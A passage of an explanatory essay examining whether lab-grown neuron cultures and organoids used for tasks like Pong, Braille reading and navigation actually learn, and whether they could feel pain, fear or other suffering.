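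A small example shows how an untrained network can help. Suppose two electrodes, A and B, each either pulse (1) or stay silent (0), and the task is to answer 1 when exactly one pulses. A decoder that only multiplies A and B by weights and adds them up cannot do this, because if A alone and B alone each give 1, both together give 2 when the answer should be 0. Now suppose the culture happens to contain a neuron, C, that fires only when both electrodes pulse. The decoder can then calculate A + B − 2C, which is right in every case. The culture has made the task possible, but C behaved this way before anyone set the task, and only the decoder learned, by finding the weight of −2.

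This example helps explain a claim by Parasma, a company Cole founded in 2026. *Parasma*, the listing by its investor Y Combinator, gives the team size as one. On 13 August 2026 the company announced that human neurons had performed a language task. According to Netherton and colleagues, its system turns text into electrical stimulation, records the response and decodes it into units of text. They report that it outperformed a linear decoder on a non-linear task. The decoder in the example is also linear, and it fails until C is added. So the neurons may have contributed something useful, but a few lines of code that multiply pairs of inputs could contribute the same kind of thing. The result is not evidence that the cells learned or understood language.

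Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln has used a CL1 as a reservoir to play the racing game Mario Kart. Yeni Akit reports that this cut training from several days to a few minutes, which makes sense if only the decoder has to be trained. In unpublished work, the group also found that the system retained its Mario Kart training after being trained on other tasks. Much of what it retained could be in the saved decoder, as long as the culture kept responding similarly.

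### Braille and the robot dog

In October 2026, *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) brought two more projects to public attention. For the Braille project, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) used FinalSpark's organoids, as described in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across raised Braille letters, and software converted the sensor's output into pulses on the eight electrodes beneath each organoid. A standard classification program then identified the letter from the spike counts over the next half-second. It was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with about 4% for guessing among 26 letters.

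The organoids received no feedback about whether the answer was right, so they could not learn the letters from their mistakes. The pulses already contained information about each letter, so the obvious control is to give them directly to the program. Liu and colleagues did this, and report that three organoids together coped better with noise and missing data than the pulses alone. That may be a real benefit, but fixed responses could produce it. For example, neurons can fire only so fast, which would limit the effect of an extreme input.

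The robot dog comes from a collaboration between Cortical Labs and Honda. In its main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 26 cultures on CL1 units to steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The rate of the pulses sent to a culture depended on whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, in front, or to the right or behind. The culture's firing made the agent turn left or right or go forward, and further pulses gave feedback on the result.

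This is better evidence than the Doom demonstration that cells adapt, because the encoder and decoder stayed fixed while the cultures played. Between trials, however, software searched 1,296 ways of delivering the pulses, over more than 4,000 hours of play. Some settings were bound to look good by luck, so the team repeated each of the best 64 four times. Twelve consistently showed learning, and the team reports that these beat a standard machine-learning program given the same amount of practice. But a trial lasted at most 150 steps, and such programs usually need far more practice than that. The task also requires little more than turning towards the smell. If a culture's activity selects among the same three moves for a robot dog, ordinary software still has to control the legs.

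### What a score can say about experience

A score measures the performance of the whole system, so it would rise if engineers gave the same spikes to a better decoder, even though nothing in the dish had changed. The move from Pong to Doom is therefore not in itself a reason to think that the newer cultures are more likely to feel something. Impressive tasks are not new, either. Buntz mentions that Thomas DeMarse used 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated F-22 fighter jet in 2004. Even if the best controls showed that the cells themselves had learned, learning in the severed spinal cord would still be a reason to doubt that learning requires experience.

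Equally, a culture could feel something even if it contributes nothing to the task. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed can't perform any physical task but may still be in pain. In the Braille experiment, the organoids would have fired in the same way if the classification program had been switched off, so if they felt anything, it didn't depend on whether the program named the right letter.

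Any experience a culture has must therefore depend on its cells, how they are connected and what stimulation they receive. Systems with similar scores can differ greatly in these respects. The Braille organoids received only the pulses that encoded each letter, whereas the Doom culture also received bursts of random stimulation after its mistakes.

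## Whether unpredictable stimulation could feel bad

DishBrain's makers expected the cultures to learn to avoid the random pulses that followed each miss. When an animal learns to avoid something, the usual explanation is that the animal finds it unpleasant. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, argue that the cultures might find the pulses unpleasant too, and that the theory behind the experiment gives DishBrain's makers a reason to worry about this.

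If they are right, the exposure is considerable, because a culture receives roughly four and a half minutes of random pulses in an average 20-minute session. The argument also applies to later systems in which random stimulation follows bad moves, such as the Doom demonstration. It does not apply to reservoir designs, which need no feedback to the neurons, as *Information Encoding and Decoding in In-Vitro Neural Networks on Micro Electrode Arrays* (Lindell, Ramstad and colleagues, 2024) points out.

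### The free energy principle

Karl Friston, who co-wrote the DishBrain paper, formulated the free energy principle, which is meant to explain how living things keep themselves intact. A fish survives only in water, and a person only with a body temperature near 37°C. A living body therefore stays within a small set of possible states, and the inputs it receives are mostly typical for its kind. An improbable input is a sign that something may be going wrong. According to the principle, living systems behave as if they were trying to minimize improbable inputs. They can do this by changing their expectations or by acting. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can stop expecting warmth or turn on the heating.

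The technical term for the improbability of an input is surprise:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability that the system's model of the world gave to the input before it arrived. The unit is the bit. An input with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and an input with a probability of one quarter carries 2. Surprise in this sense is only a number, and a system can have a great deal of it without feeling startled.

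Suppose each random pulse after a miss is equally likely to come from any of the eight electrodes. Each pulse then has a probability of 1/8 and carries 3 bits of surprise. Five pulses a second for four seconds make 20 pulses, which together carry 60 bits. A pulse that the culture fully expected would have a probability of 1 and carry no surprise.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that the culture considers a pulse equally likely on each of the eight electrodes. If it instead expected half the pulses on one electrode and the rest spread evenly over the other seven, a pulse on the first would carry 1 bit and a pulse on any other about 3.8. Nobody knows what a culture expects, or whether it expects anything. The figures also leave out the random timing of the real pulses, which adds to the surprise.

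A creature usually cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its input. It can use free energy instead, which is easier to calculate and equals surprise plus a penalty for how far the creature's guess about the causes is from the best possible guess. The penalty is never negative, so surprise cannot exceed free energy, and a creature that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

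Kagan and colleagues inferred that unpredictable input should be enough to teach a culture Pong. A culture receives this input when it misses the ball, so one that acted to make its input more predictable would hit the ball more often, whether or not it felt anything.

### From surprise to unpleasantness

In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms sets out a theory he developed with Friston. He proposes that organisms feel rising uncertainty as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant, and he describes consciousness as "felt uncertainty". If all experience begins with these feelings, any experience a culture had would involve pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Milford and colleagues conclude that, on this theory, asking whether DishBrain is conscious amounts to asking whether it has morally relevant experiences.

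Milford and colleagues argue that if the cultures act to reduce uncertainty, and if uncertainty feels bad, the random pulses after a miss may feel bad. They do not claim to have shown this. They accept that many predictive processes are unconscious, and they consider consciousness questionable in a culture of about a million neurons. They are more worried about the larger and more complex systems that may follow.

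DishBrain's makers could accept the free energy principle and still reject Solms's theory of feeling. Friston did not devise the principle as a theory of consciousness, and his work with Solms does not commit Friston's nine co-authors on the DishBrain paper to the same conclusions. In a 2022 commentary, Kagan and others distinguished the ability to respond to input from conscious experience, and cited blindsight in support. The argument that the makers' own theory implies a risk of suffering therefore applies only to those who also accept Solms's theory.

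The principle also applies too broadly to be a test for feeling. Kagan and colleagues describe it as applying at every scale to any self-organising system that is separate from its environment. That would include bacteria, plants and the kidney cells the team used as a control. If lowering surprise were enough for feeling, the kidney cells would feel something too. Solms agrees that it is not enough, and does not think that thermostats are conscious or that all living things are. The human body also regulates its blood pressure without any feeling.

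Solms adds that an animal must choose between competing needs. It may be thirsty, hungry and in danger at the same moment, but it cannot deal with everything at once, and eating will not make up for a lack of water. Reflexes can handle familiar situations, but in a new one the animal has to judge which need is most urgent. According to Solms, feeling serves this purpose. The most urgent need becomes conscious as thirst or fear, and the animal can tell from changes in the feeling whether its actions are working. He locates the ranking of needs in the midbrain.

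A DishBrain culture has no such ranking to do. Its cells need oxygen, nutrients and a steady temperature, but an incubator and the laboratory's staff provide these, and nothing the culture does in the game affects the supply. In pilot tests, cells survived up to an hour of stimulation at up to 3,000 millivolts, 20 times the strength of the random pulses, with no significant change in their spontaneous activity afterwards. They did not tolerate sessions longer than about an hour and a half, probably because the wells warmed up and liquid evaporated. The pulses the culture was supposed to avoid therefore seem to have been harmless, and the game gave it no information about the warming and evaporation that probably did harm it.

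Other researchers describe cultures as lacking needs or values of their own. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, an earlier study of cultured networks, lists behavioural drives among the things such networks lack. Montoya and Montoya (2023) argue in *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* that DishBrain could be conscious, but note that it has no value system.

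Milford and colleagues could reply that, under the free energy principle, every system prefers predictable input. This raises the old puzzle of why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark, silent room. Friston and others have answered that evolution gives animals expectations about eating and moving around, so an animal starving in a dark room would find its situation very surprising. But evolution has not prepared a sheet of cortical cells on a chip to expect orderly pulses, and the cells lose nothing they need when the pulses are disorderly.

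Under Solms's theory, there would be more reason for concern about a culture that controlled its own temperature and nutrient supply, and had to choose which to prioritize in unfamiliar conditions, than about a larger culture or one with a higher game score.

### Metzinger's four conditions

Milford and colleagues also test DishBrain against the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering, which he intends to apply to any system, whatever it is made of (*Artificial Suffering*, 2021). In his view, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, is in a state with negative valence, and cannot recognise that state as a mere representation. He does not claim that a system meeting all four conditions must suffer.

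He admits that there is no agreed theory of consciousness to apply. As a placeholder, he suggests that a conscious system has a model of everything it could attend to, and that this model is one of the things it represents. Nobody has found anything like this in a culture, and the Pong experiment was not designed to look for it. Milford and colleagues use Solms's theory to argue that a sufficiently complex DishBrain could be conscious.

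The self-model matters because it makes suffering the system's own. Metzinger thinks experience can occur without this sense of ownership. Milford and colleagues suggest DishBrain may have a rudimentary self-model, because it adapts and self-models help organisms adapt to changing environments. But a severed spinal cord adapts too, and even if self-models help with adaptation, not everything that adapts must have one.

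DishBrain also had little information from which to build a self-model. Animals have proprioception, the sense of where the parts of their body are, but Kagan and colleagues could not provide a meaningful equivalent. The culture received the ball's position relative to the paddle, with no separate signal for the paddle itself. Metzinger's condition may not be necessary, however, since an agonising experience might be bad even if the system had no sense of whose it was.

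Metzinger holds that negative valence requires preferences that can be frustrated. Milford and colleagues rely instead on Solms's theory, in which prediction errors are unpleasant. Their case for this condition has the same gap as before, because nothing shows that the random pulses frustrate any need the culture has.

Metzinger calls a representation transparent when the system cannot tell that it is a representation, so its content seems real. A nightmare is usually transparent because the dreamer takes the danger to be real, whereas a lucid dreamer knows it is a dream. Milford and colleagues point out that stepping back from an experience takes extra computation and seems to have evolved rarely, so a culture probably can't do it. That is plausible, but it means only that a culture could not step back from a bad experience if it had one.

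Milford and colleagues conclude that the experiment provides no clear evidence of suffering. They still think it is compatible with Metzinger's conditions, and they call for limits on such research. But compatibility is a low standard, and for the first three conditions they have shown only that nobody can rule them out.

### What the entropy measurements showed

Kagan and colleagues tried to check whether surprise in the cultures rose and fell as the theory predicts. They could not measure it directly, so they used the entropy of the neurons' firing as a stand-in. Entropy is average surprise. For a recording site that either registers a spike in a short interval or does not, it is

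*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a spike. Entropy is zero if a spike is certain or impossible, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if the chances are even. The team calculated it for groups of 50 neighbouring electrodes in windows of a tenth of a second.

Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses that followed a miss, as the team had predicted. Even then, it stayed below its resting level. If higher entropy meant a more unpleasant experience, the cultures would have felt worse at rest than just after missing the ball.

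In the follow-up experiment, silence after a miss raised entropy more than random pulses did, yet the cultures that received silence learned less. If the cultures were learning to escape high entropy, those that received silence should have learned more.

Kagan and colleagues respond that the entropy of the neurons' firing need not match the unpredictability of their input. Random pulses are less predictable than silence followed by a ball moving in a random direction, so the cultures did learn more from the less predictable input. The researchers describe the results as supportive but not conclusive. Their response is reasonable, but if entropy in the neurons is a poor guide to the surprise that drives learning, its rise after random pulses is only weak evidence for the theory.

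The measure may also be flawed. To compare the types of feedback, the team divided entropy by the number of spikes, and this ratio rises when neurons fire less. If the probability of a spike falls from 0.1 to 0.05, entropy drops from 0.47 to 0.29 bits, but entropy per spike rises from 4.7 to 5.7 bits. So if the neurons fired less once stimulation stopped, the score could have risen while their firing became more predictable. The silence result is therefore weaker evidence against Milford and colleagues than it appears.

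### Learning that stops the stimulation

Cultures can learn to avoid stimulation through synaptic changes that involve no unpleasant feeling. The evidence goes back to experiments on rat cortical cultures that Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom published in 2001. *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays* describes how they pulsed a pair of electrodes every one to three seconds and stopped when the culture gave a chosen response, or after ten minutes at most. Over repeated rounds, the cultures needed fewer pulses to produce the response.

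Other researchers found this hard to repeat. In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) report that the method failed in some experiments but improved the response on average. It also changed the cultures' connections much more than a similar period of random stimulation or no stimulation did.

Marom proposed that stimulation keeps changing a network's arrangement until it happens to reach one that produces the right response. The stimulation then stops, and the network keeps that arrangement. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, object that the next round of stimulation should then disturb the successful arrangement, and that it is unclear why repeated rounds help. They propose an explanation based on spike timing.

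Many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weaken if it fires up to about 20 milliseconds after. Suppose a pulse makes neuron A fire, A makes neuron B fire, and B's firing switches off the pulses. A has fired just before B, and no new pulse makes A fire just after B, so the connection from A to B strengthens and B responds sooner next time. If B's firing switches the pulses on instead, A fires just after B, and the connection weakens. Over time the network does more of what stops stimulation and less of what starts it, although each synapse responds only to the timing of two cells.

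Sinapayen and colleagues tested the idea in simulated networks of 100 neurons. Eighteen of 20 networks learned the required response without any reward signal, and none learned it without stimulation. A simulated robot also learned to avoid walls using the same rule. Hardly anyone would say these small simulations found the stimulation unpleasant, so learned avoidance is poor evidence that a culture finds stimulation unpleasant.

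Living cultures have steered a cart around obstacles in a similar way. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* describes an experiment in which each crash triggered two seconds of pulses at 20 per second, and the culture learned to avoid crashing. The paper cautions against saying that the cart "does not like to crash". The pulses came at a steady rate, which suggests that feedback can teach a culture without being random.

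Stimulation avoidance does not fit DishBrain's results perfectly. A hit brought 80 pulses across eight electrodes, while a miss brought about 20 stronger pulses and then a pause, so a culture that avoided pulses might have learned to miss. Avoidance should have encouraged missing even more in the condition where misses brought only silence, but those cultures did somewhat better than cultures that received no feedback.

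Kagan and colleagues mention another possibility that fits their results better. The rapid, regular pulses after a hit may stabilise the connections that were active at the time, while the random pulses after a miss disrupt them. Firing patterns that led to hits would then tend to last longer. On this explanation, random pulses have a special role in learning but need not feel like anything.

### How to tell the explanations apart

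In DishBrain, the feedback after hits and misses differed in strength, duration and number of pulses as well as in predictability. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by changing the feedback while restarting the ball the same way each time.

| After a hit | After a miss | If cultures avoid unpredictability | If cultures avoid stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pulses | Strong pulses in a fixed, regular pattern | Little improvement | Improvement |
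| A few random pulses | Many regular pulses of the same strength | Play gets worse | Play improves |
| No extra pulses | The same irregular sequence every time | Improvement slows as the sequence becomes familiar | Improvement continues |

The last test would also help to check whether random pulses work by disrupting connections. An irregular sequence should disrupt them about as much on its hundredth repetition as on its first, even though a culture that had learned the sequence could by then predict it. Researchers would first have to show that the culture fired differently in response to the familiar sequence than to a new one. Otherwise, steady improvement might only mean that the culture had never learned the sequence.

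If cultures avoided regular pulses as readily as random ones, Milford and colleagues would lose their reason for thinking that unpredictability in particular is bad for a culture. If cultures avoided only random pulses, they would keep that reason, but would still need Solms's theory to infer unpleasant feeling from uncertainty.

A test closer to Solms's theory would give a culture two needs that it had to meet through its own activity, then put it in unfamiliar conditions. If the culture switched flexibly between the needs according to which was more urgent, it would be performing the function that Solms attributes to feeling. That would still not prove that it felt anything, and the experiment would carry an ethical risk because, as Metzinger warns, the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

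## The pathways of pain and fear

The argument that random pulses might feel bad to a culture depends on a contested theory about uncertainty. Pain and fear are more familiar kinds of suffering, and neuroscientists have traced many of the nerve cells involved in them. DishBrain, a layer of cortical cells, lacks nearly all of these, so it is very unlikely to feel pain or fear as animals do. But people also suffer in ways that do not involve these pathways.

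### From the skin to the cortex

When someone touches a hot stove, the heat opens channels in nociceptors, nerve cells whose endings respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to cause injury. Their cell bodies sit in the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters beside the spinal cord. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) describes the textbook route from there. Fast and slow fibres carry the signal into the back of the spinal cord and pass it to a second set of neurons, whose fibres cross to the other side of the cord and run up to the thalamus. A third set runs from the thalamus to the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that contains a map of the body.

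The textbook route leaves out two important branches. About half of the fibres that climb to the thalamus in this tract start in the outermost layer of the cord's grey matter. Tracing studies in monkeys and other primates suggest that these fibres connect through their own part of the thalamus to the back of the insula, an area of cortex inside a deep fold at the side of the brain. The other branch goes through the brainstem to the amygdala. Electrodes inside patients' brains detect the first cortical response about a fifth of a second after a painful laser pulse, in the back of the insula and the nearby secondary somatosensory cortex. The amygdala responds at the same time as the insula, so the two branches seem to work in parallel.

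Many researchers assign the two sides of pain to different parts of this network. Gerrans (2024) describes this view in *Pain suffering and the self* before criticising it. In this view, the somatosensory cortex and the back of the insula register where an injury is and how strong the sensation is. The front of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain, make the sensation distressing. The effects of opioids provide some support for this division. Even the lowest dose of an opioid has its full effect on activity in the amygdala, the front of the insula and the cingulate, and patients often say that opioids leave the pain in place but make it bother them less.

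### When the signal and the suffering come apart

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. They called her condition pain asymbolia. Patients with asymbolia say they feel pain, sometimes intense, but it does not distress them and they do nothing to avoid it. Bergeron and colleagues count only about 30 reported cases, and *Pain asymbolia*, a German review, credits Schilder with documenting eleven between 1928 and 1930. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six more patients, all with damage that included the insula. These patients did not pull away from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

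Other people are born unable to feel pain. Gerrans cites a woman who often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed an injury. In some families the cause is a mutation that disables NaV1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nociceptors and helps them fire. People with congenital insensitivity can still be upset by seeing someone else's injury, and their insula and cingulate respond normally when they watch others in pain. They seem to have much of the brain's machinery for distress but lack the bodily signal that would normally set it off, whereas patients with asymbolia receive that signal but aren't distressed by it.

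Gerrans doubts that the brain separates these functions so neatly. If the front of the insula produces distress, damage there should cause asymbolia, but the damage is usually at the back. He also discusses the philosopher Colin Klein's proposal that asymbolia removes the sense that the pain is one's own. People with depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself, sometimes describe their pain this way. On either explanation, injury signals reach the patient's cortex without making the patient suffer.

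Pain behaviour can also occur without distress. Some patients who had a lobotomy for chronic pain said their pain was as strong as before but no longer troubled them. They still flinched from painful stimuli, sometimes more than they had before the operation. So pulling away from a stimulus is an unreliable sign of suffering, even in humans.

### Why a pulse to the cortex is not a pain signal

A spike in a nociceptor is the same kind of electrical event as a spike in any other neuron. It counts as a pain signal because an actual or threatened injury caused it and because of where it goes next. No injury caused DishBrain's pulses, and they went straight to cortical neurons that had no connection to a spinal cord or thalamus.

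Stimulating the brains of awake patients gives more direct evidence. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues analysed pulses to 4,160 sites in the cortex of 164 people with epilepsy. According to Bergeron and colleagues, only 60 of these sites (1.4%) produced pain, mostly in the secondary somatosensory cortex and the back of the insula. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* reports that stimulating even the primary somatosensory cortex, where the textbook route ends, produces tingling and sensations of temperature change but not pain. Since pulses to the cortex rarely hurt people who can feel pain, there is little reason to expect them to hurt an isolated layer of cortical cells.

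Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, add that the brain has no pain receptors of its own, so organoids might not be vulnerable to pain. However, they note that the meninges, the membranes around the brain, do have pain receptors, and that an organoid might develop them.

The lack of nociceptors does not rule out pain, however, because pain can start in the cortex. Bergeron and colleagues describe a patient whose seizures began in a small malformation at the back of the right insula. During an attack he screamed and felt intense burning over the left half of his body, although nothing was injuring him. The attacks stopped after surgeons destroyed the abnormal tissue with heat. Cortical activity can therefore cause pain without any signal from the body, at least when the cortex is part of a whole brain.

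The same research group also saw four patients whose seizure activity stayed mostly within this region. The patients were alert and responsive and behaved as if in pain, but did not report feeling any. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that activity even in the part of the cortex most closely tied to pain must involve other areas for a person to feel pain. DishBrain's mouse cultures may include some cells that would have become part of the insula, but those cells have none of its connections.

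### The Stanford assembloid

In April 2025 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University reported a culture that resembled the pain pathway much more closely. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the researchers turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells and grew four kinds of organoid, which modelled the dorsal root ganglion, the back of the spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Each organoid was about two and a half millimetres across and contained close to a million cells. The researchers lined them up in order, and about 100 days later the organoids had fused on their own into a strand one centimetre long.

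| Part of the pathway | Flat cortical culture | Stanford assembloid |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors and dorsal root ganglion | Absent | Sensory organoid |
| Back of the spinal cord | Absent | Spinal organoid |
| Thalamus | Absent | Thalamic organoid |
| Somatosensory cortex | Cortical cells without its layout | Cortical organoid |
| Insula and anterior cingulate | Absent as organised regions | Absent |
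| Amygdala | Absent | Absent |

The neurons had formed working connections from each organoid to the next. Waves of activity appeared without any stimulus, starting in the sensory organoid and passing through the spinal and thalamic organoids to the cortical one. The team then applied capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers burn, to the sensory organoid. This immediately set off more waves.

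They also changed the gene for the NaV1.7 channel in the sensory organoid. One version of the gene causes extreme sensitivity to pain, sometimes called man-on-fire syndrome. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs* (2025) explains that people with this condition feel searing pain in response to mild warmth. Assembloids with this version of the gene produced waves more often. When the team disabled the channel instead, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the four organoids no longer fired in step. Pașca, who had not expected this, said that the sensory neurons "failed to engage the rest of the network in a coordinated manner".

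The review *Decoding Pain* reports a similar result in a simpler culture of mouse cells, where drugs blocking NaV1.7 and a related channel in sensory neurons weakened those neurons' transmission to spinal neurons.

The assembloid's responses match what the two mutations do to people, which is good evidence that it models the signal well. But NaV1.7 acts mainly in the first cells of the chain. A change there would alter activity in all the later cells whether or not any of it was felt, so the match with patients' pain is not evidence that the assembloid felt pain.

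### Testing the claim that it cannot feel pain

Pașca says that the assembloids do not feel pain, because other brain centres have to process the signal before it becomes unpleasant. The bioethicist Alta Charo makes the same argument in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*. She accepts that the public may think the tissue is suffering simply because it has a pain pathway, but in her view it does not suffer if the pathway for emotional aversion is missing.

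Part of this argument is well supported. Patients with asymbolia show that signals of injury can travel from the skin to the cortex without causing distress, and the assembloid reproduces only part of that route. Guo-li Ming of the University of Pennsylvania told New Hampshire Public Radio that the model has one of the two major pathways that carry pain signals to the brain in people.

The argument also assumes that scientists know which pathway produces the aversion. The case of a patient known as Roger casts doubt on this. When he was 28, a viral brain infection destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate, 90% of his insula and both amygdalae. If these areas were necessary for pain to feel bad, Roger should have been indifferent to it. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this when he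 was 55. The researchers asked him to keep a hand in water at 0 °C for as long as he could, once on each of four days. He rated the strength of the pain on two days and its unpleasantness on the other two.

Roger kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, while 29 healthy men lasted 185. His ratings reached the top of the scale on three of the four days and 8.7 out of 10 on the other. He shouted throughout, and on one day said "I want it out!" In warm water he felt almost no pain, although a curtain hid his hand and nobody had told him which tank it was going into. The healthy men were mostly much younger, so the comparison is a poor guide to whether his pain was stronger than normal, but he plainly found it unpleasant.

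Operations on the anterior cingulate support the same conclusion. Surgeons have deliberately damaged it to relieve chronic pain, and early reports described patients who still felt pain but minded it less. Feinstein and colleagues note that most of these studies had poor controls. In a later study, most patients reported only mild improvement after a year. Only two studies carefully measured how a patient responded to painful heat or cold after the operation, and in both the patient found the heat or cold more unpleasant than before.

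Roger's brain had 27 years to reorganise, so other areas may have taken over from those he lost. Either way, his case shows that pain can feel bad without the insula, the cingulate and the amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues could not identify the areas responsible, because he moved too much during brain scans. Their candidates include the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex, the two brain areas the assembloid was built to model. The assembloid's lack of the usual "emotional" areas is therefore weaker evidence than Charo's argument requires.

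This does not make the assembloid likely to suffer. Roger also had a largely intact brainstem and most of the rest of his cortex, and he was awake and talking. There is no sign that the assembloid has experiences of any kind, and Goldman reports that its tissue corresponds to an early phase of fetal development. Koplin and Savulescu cite estimates that consciousness begins at around 25 weeks of pregnancy and the perception of pain at around 30, though they think consciousness at 20 weeks cannot be ruled out. The tissue's immaturity seems a better reason than the missing pathway to accept Pașca's conclusion, but the tissue may not stay immature. His laboratory is trying to speed up the assembloids' development, and Undark reports that organoids kept for more than nine months develop some features that brain cells have after birth.

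Sitaraman gives another reason for doubt in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, saying that the model lacks the descending pathway that "creates the feeling of pain". Kirsty Bannister, a pain researcher at Imperial College London, agrees in the article that the assembloids cannot model the experience of pain. But she describes the descending pathway as a way for the brain to modulate signals in the spinal cord. Losing such a control could make pain worse. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to Roger, whose missing brain areas may normally reduce pain.

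### The amygdala and the feeling of fear

In the best-known experiments on fear, a rat hears a tone and then receives a mild shock to its feet. After a few repetitions, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. Signals about the tone and the shock meet in one part of the amygdala, where the synapses carrying the tone signal grow stronger. Another part of the amygdala can then respond to the tone by activating the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce the freezing and the rise in blood pressure.

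Joseph LeDoux, who traced much of this circuit, argued in 2014 that it should not be called a fear circuit. In his view, it detects threats and organises defences, and can do both unconsciously. He argued that the feeling of fear arises separately, when networks in the cortex combine information about the threat, the state of the body and memories into an awareness that one is in danger. The case of the blind patient described earlier, who learned to startle at a cue he could not see, fits this account. Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington rejected it in 2018, defending the older view that a single system produces both the defensive behaviour and the feeling.

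If LeDoux's distinction is right, an organoid that resembled the amygdala could learn to respond to a tone paired with a shock without feeling afraid. But he places the feeling of fear in the cortex, and DishBrain is made from cortical neurons. On his account, though, the cortex can produce fear only if there is something to be afraid of. A culture on a chip has no body in danger, no circuit that signals a threat, and no known way to represent itself as at risk.

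Fear can also occur without the amygdala. A woman known as S.M. lost both amygdalae to Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, and showed no fear of live snakes or of a haunted house. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* describes a patient with this kind of damage who could not learn responses to unpleasant stimuli or recognise fearful ones. But in 2013 Feinstein and others asked S.M. and two more patients without working amygdalae to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, and all three had a panic attack, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers.

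Carbon dioxide has this effect on many people. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) gave four gas mixtures to 64 healthy volunteers and found that the bad feeling, which resembled panic, grew stronger with the dose. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* suggests that people can feel anxious after breathing the gas without showing the defensive responses that the amygdala coordinates, which is the reverse of what happened to the blind patient.

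A rise in carbon dioxide is an internal sign of suffocation, and the brain can evidently turn it into terror by a route that bypasses the amygdala. So the lack of an amygdala does not by itself prove that a culture is incapable of fear. But this route requires cells that measure carbon dioxide or acidity, and a nervous system that treats a rise as an emergency. The likely sites include the hypothalamus and several groups of cells in the brainstem, and a cortical culture has none of these.

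### Suffering without pain or fear

The best objection to this anatomical evidence is that it covers only some kinds of suffering. Nausea, grief and depression can be dreadful without any injury or threat. A culture without the pathways of pain and fear cannot feel pain or fear as animals do, but it might have some other unpleasant state, perhaps one that no animal has. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid might suffer from sensory deprivation, but they mention this only as an example and do not explain why a lack of input would be bad for it.

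Lack of input is not always unpleasant. Some people pay to float in dark, silent tanks, although long isolation can be torture. People who have been blind from birth do not generally experience their lack of sight as darkness. Deprivation seems to hurt when someone lacks something they need, want or are used to. An organoid that has never received sensory input has not become used to it, so on this point there would be more reason to worry about a culture that had received patterned signals for months and then lost them.

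Cultured neurons react when their activity stops. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues used a drug to silence rat cortical neurons in a dish for two days, and found that the neurons' synapses had become stronger, which makes the cells more sensitive to any remaining signals. Although this is a response to deprivation, individual neurons can make the adjustment, and nothing about it suggests distress.

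For "deprivation" to mean more than this, losing the input would have to put the whole network into a state that lasted until the input returned and that made the network more likely to restore it. Researchers could test for this by giving a culture patterned input for several months and then withdrawing it. After that, one firing pattern would restore the input, while another would produce the same number of pulses in no particular order. Learning by stimulation avoidance predicts that the culture would produce both firing patterns less often. If the culture instead learned to restore the patterned input, and did so more readily the longer it had gone without, it would have something that worked like a desire.

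Even then, the want might be unconscious. Koplin and Savulescu raise the possibility of deprivation only for organoids that are already conscious, and in 2020 they thought existing organoids were unlikely to be. A test of this kind could show what would be bad for a culture if it had experiences, but not whether it has them.

Without some link between a culture's feelings and what its cells are doing, nobody could tell whether it felt good or bad, or know what to change. If unpleasantness is a raw quality of experience, a culture might feel bad with no effect on anything it does, but it is just as conceivable that it feels good, or that it feels worse when researchers try to help it.

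## The midbrain and brainstem

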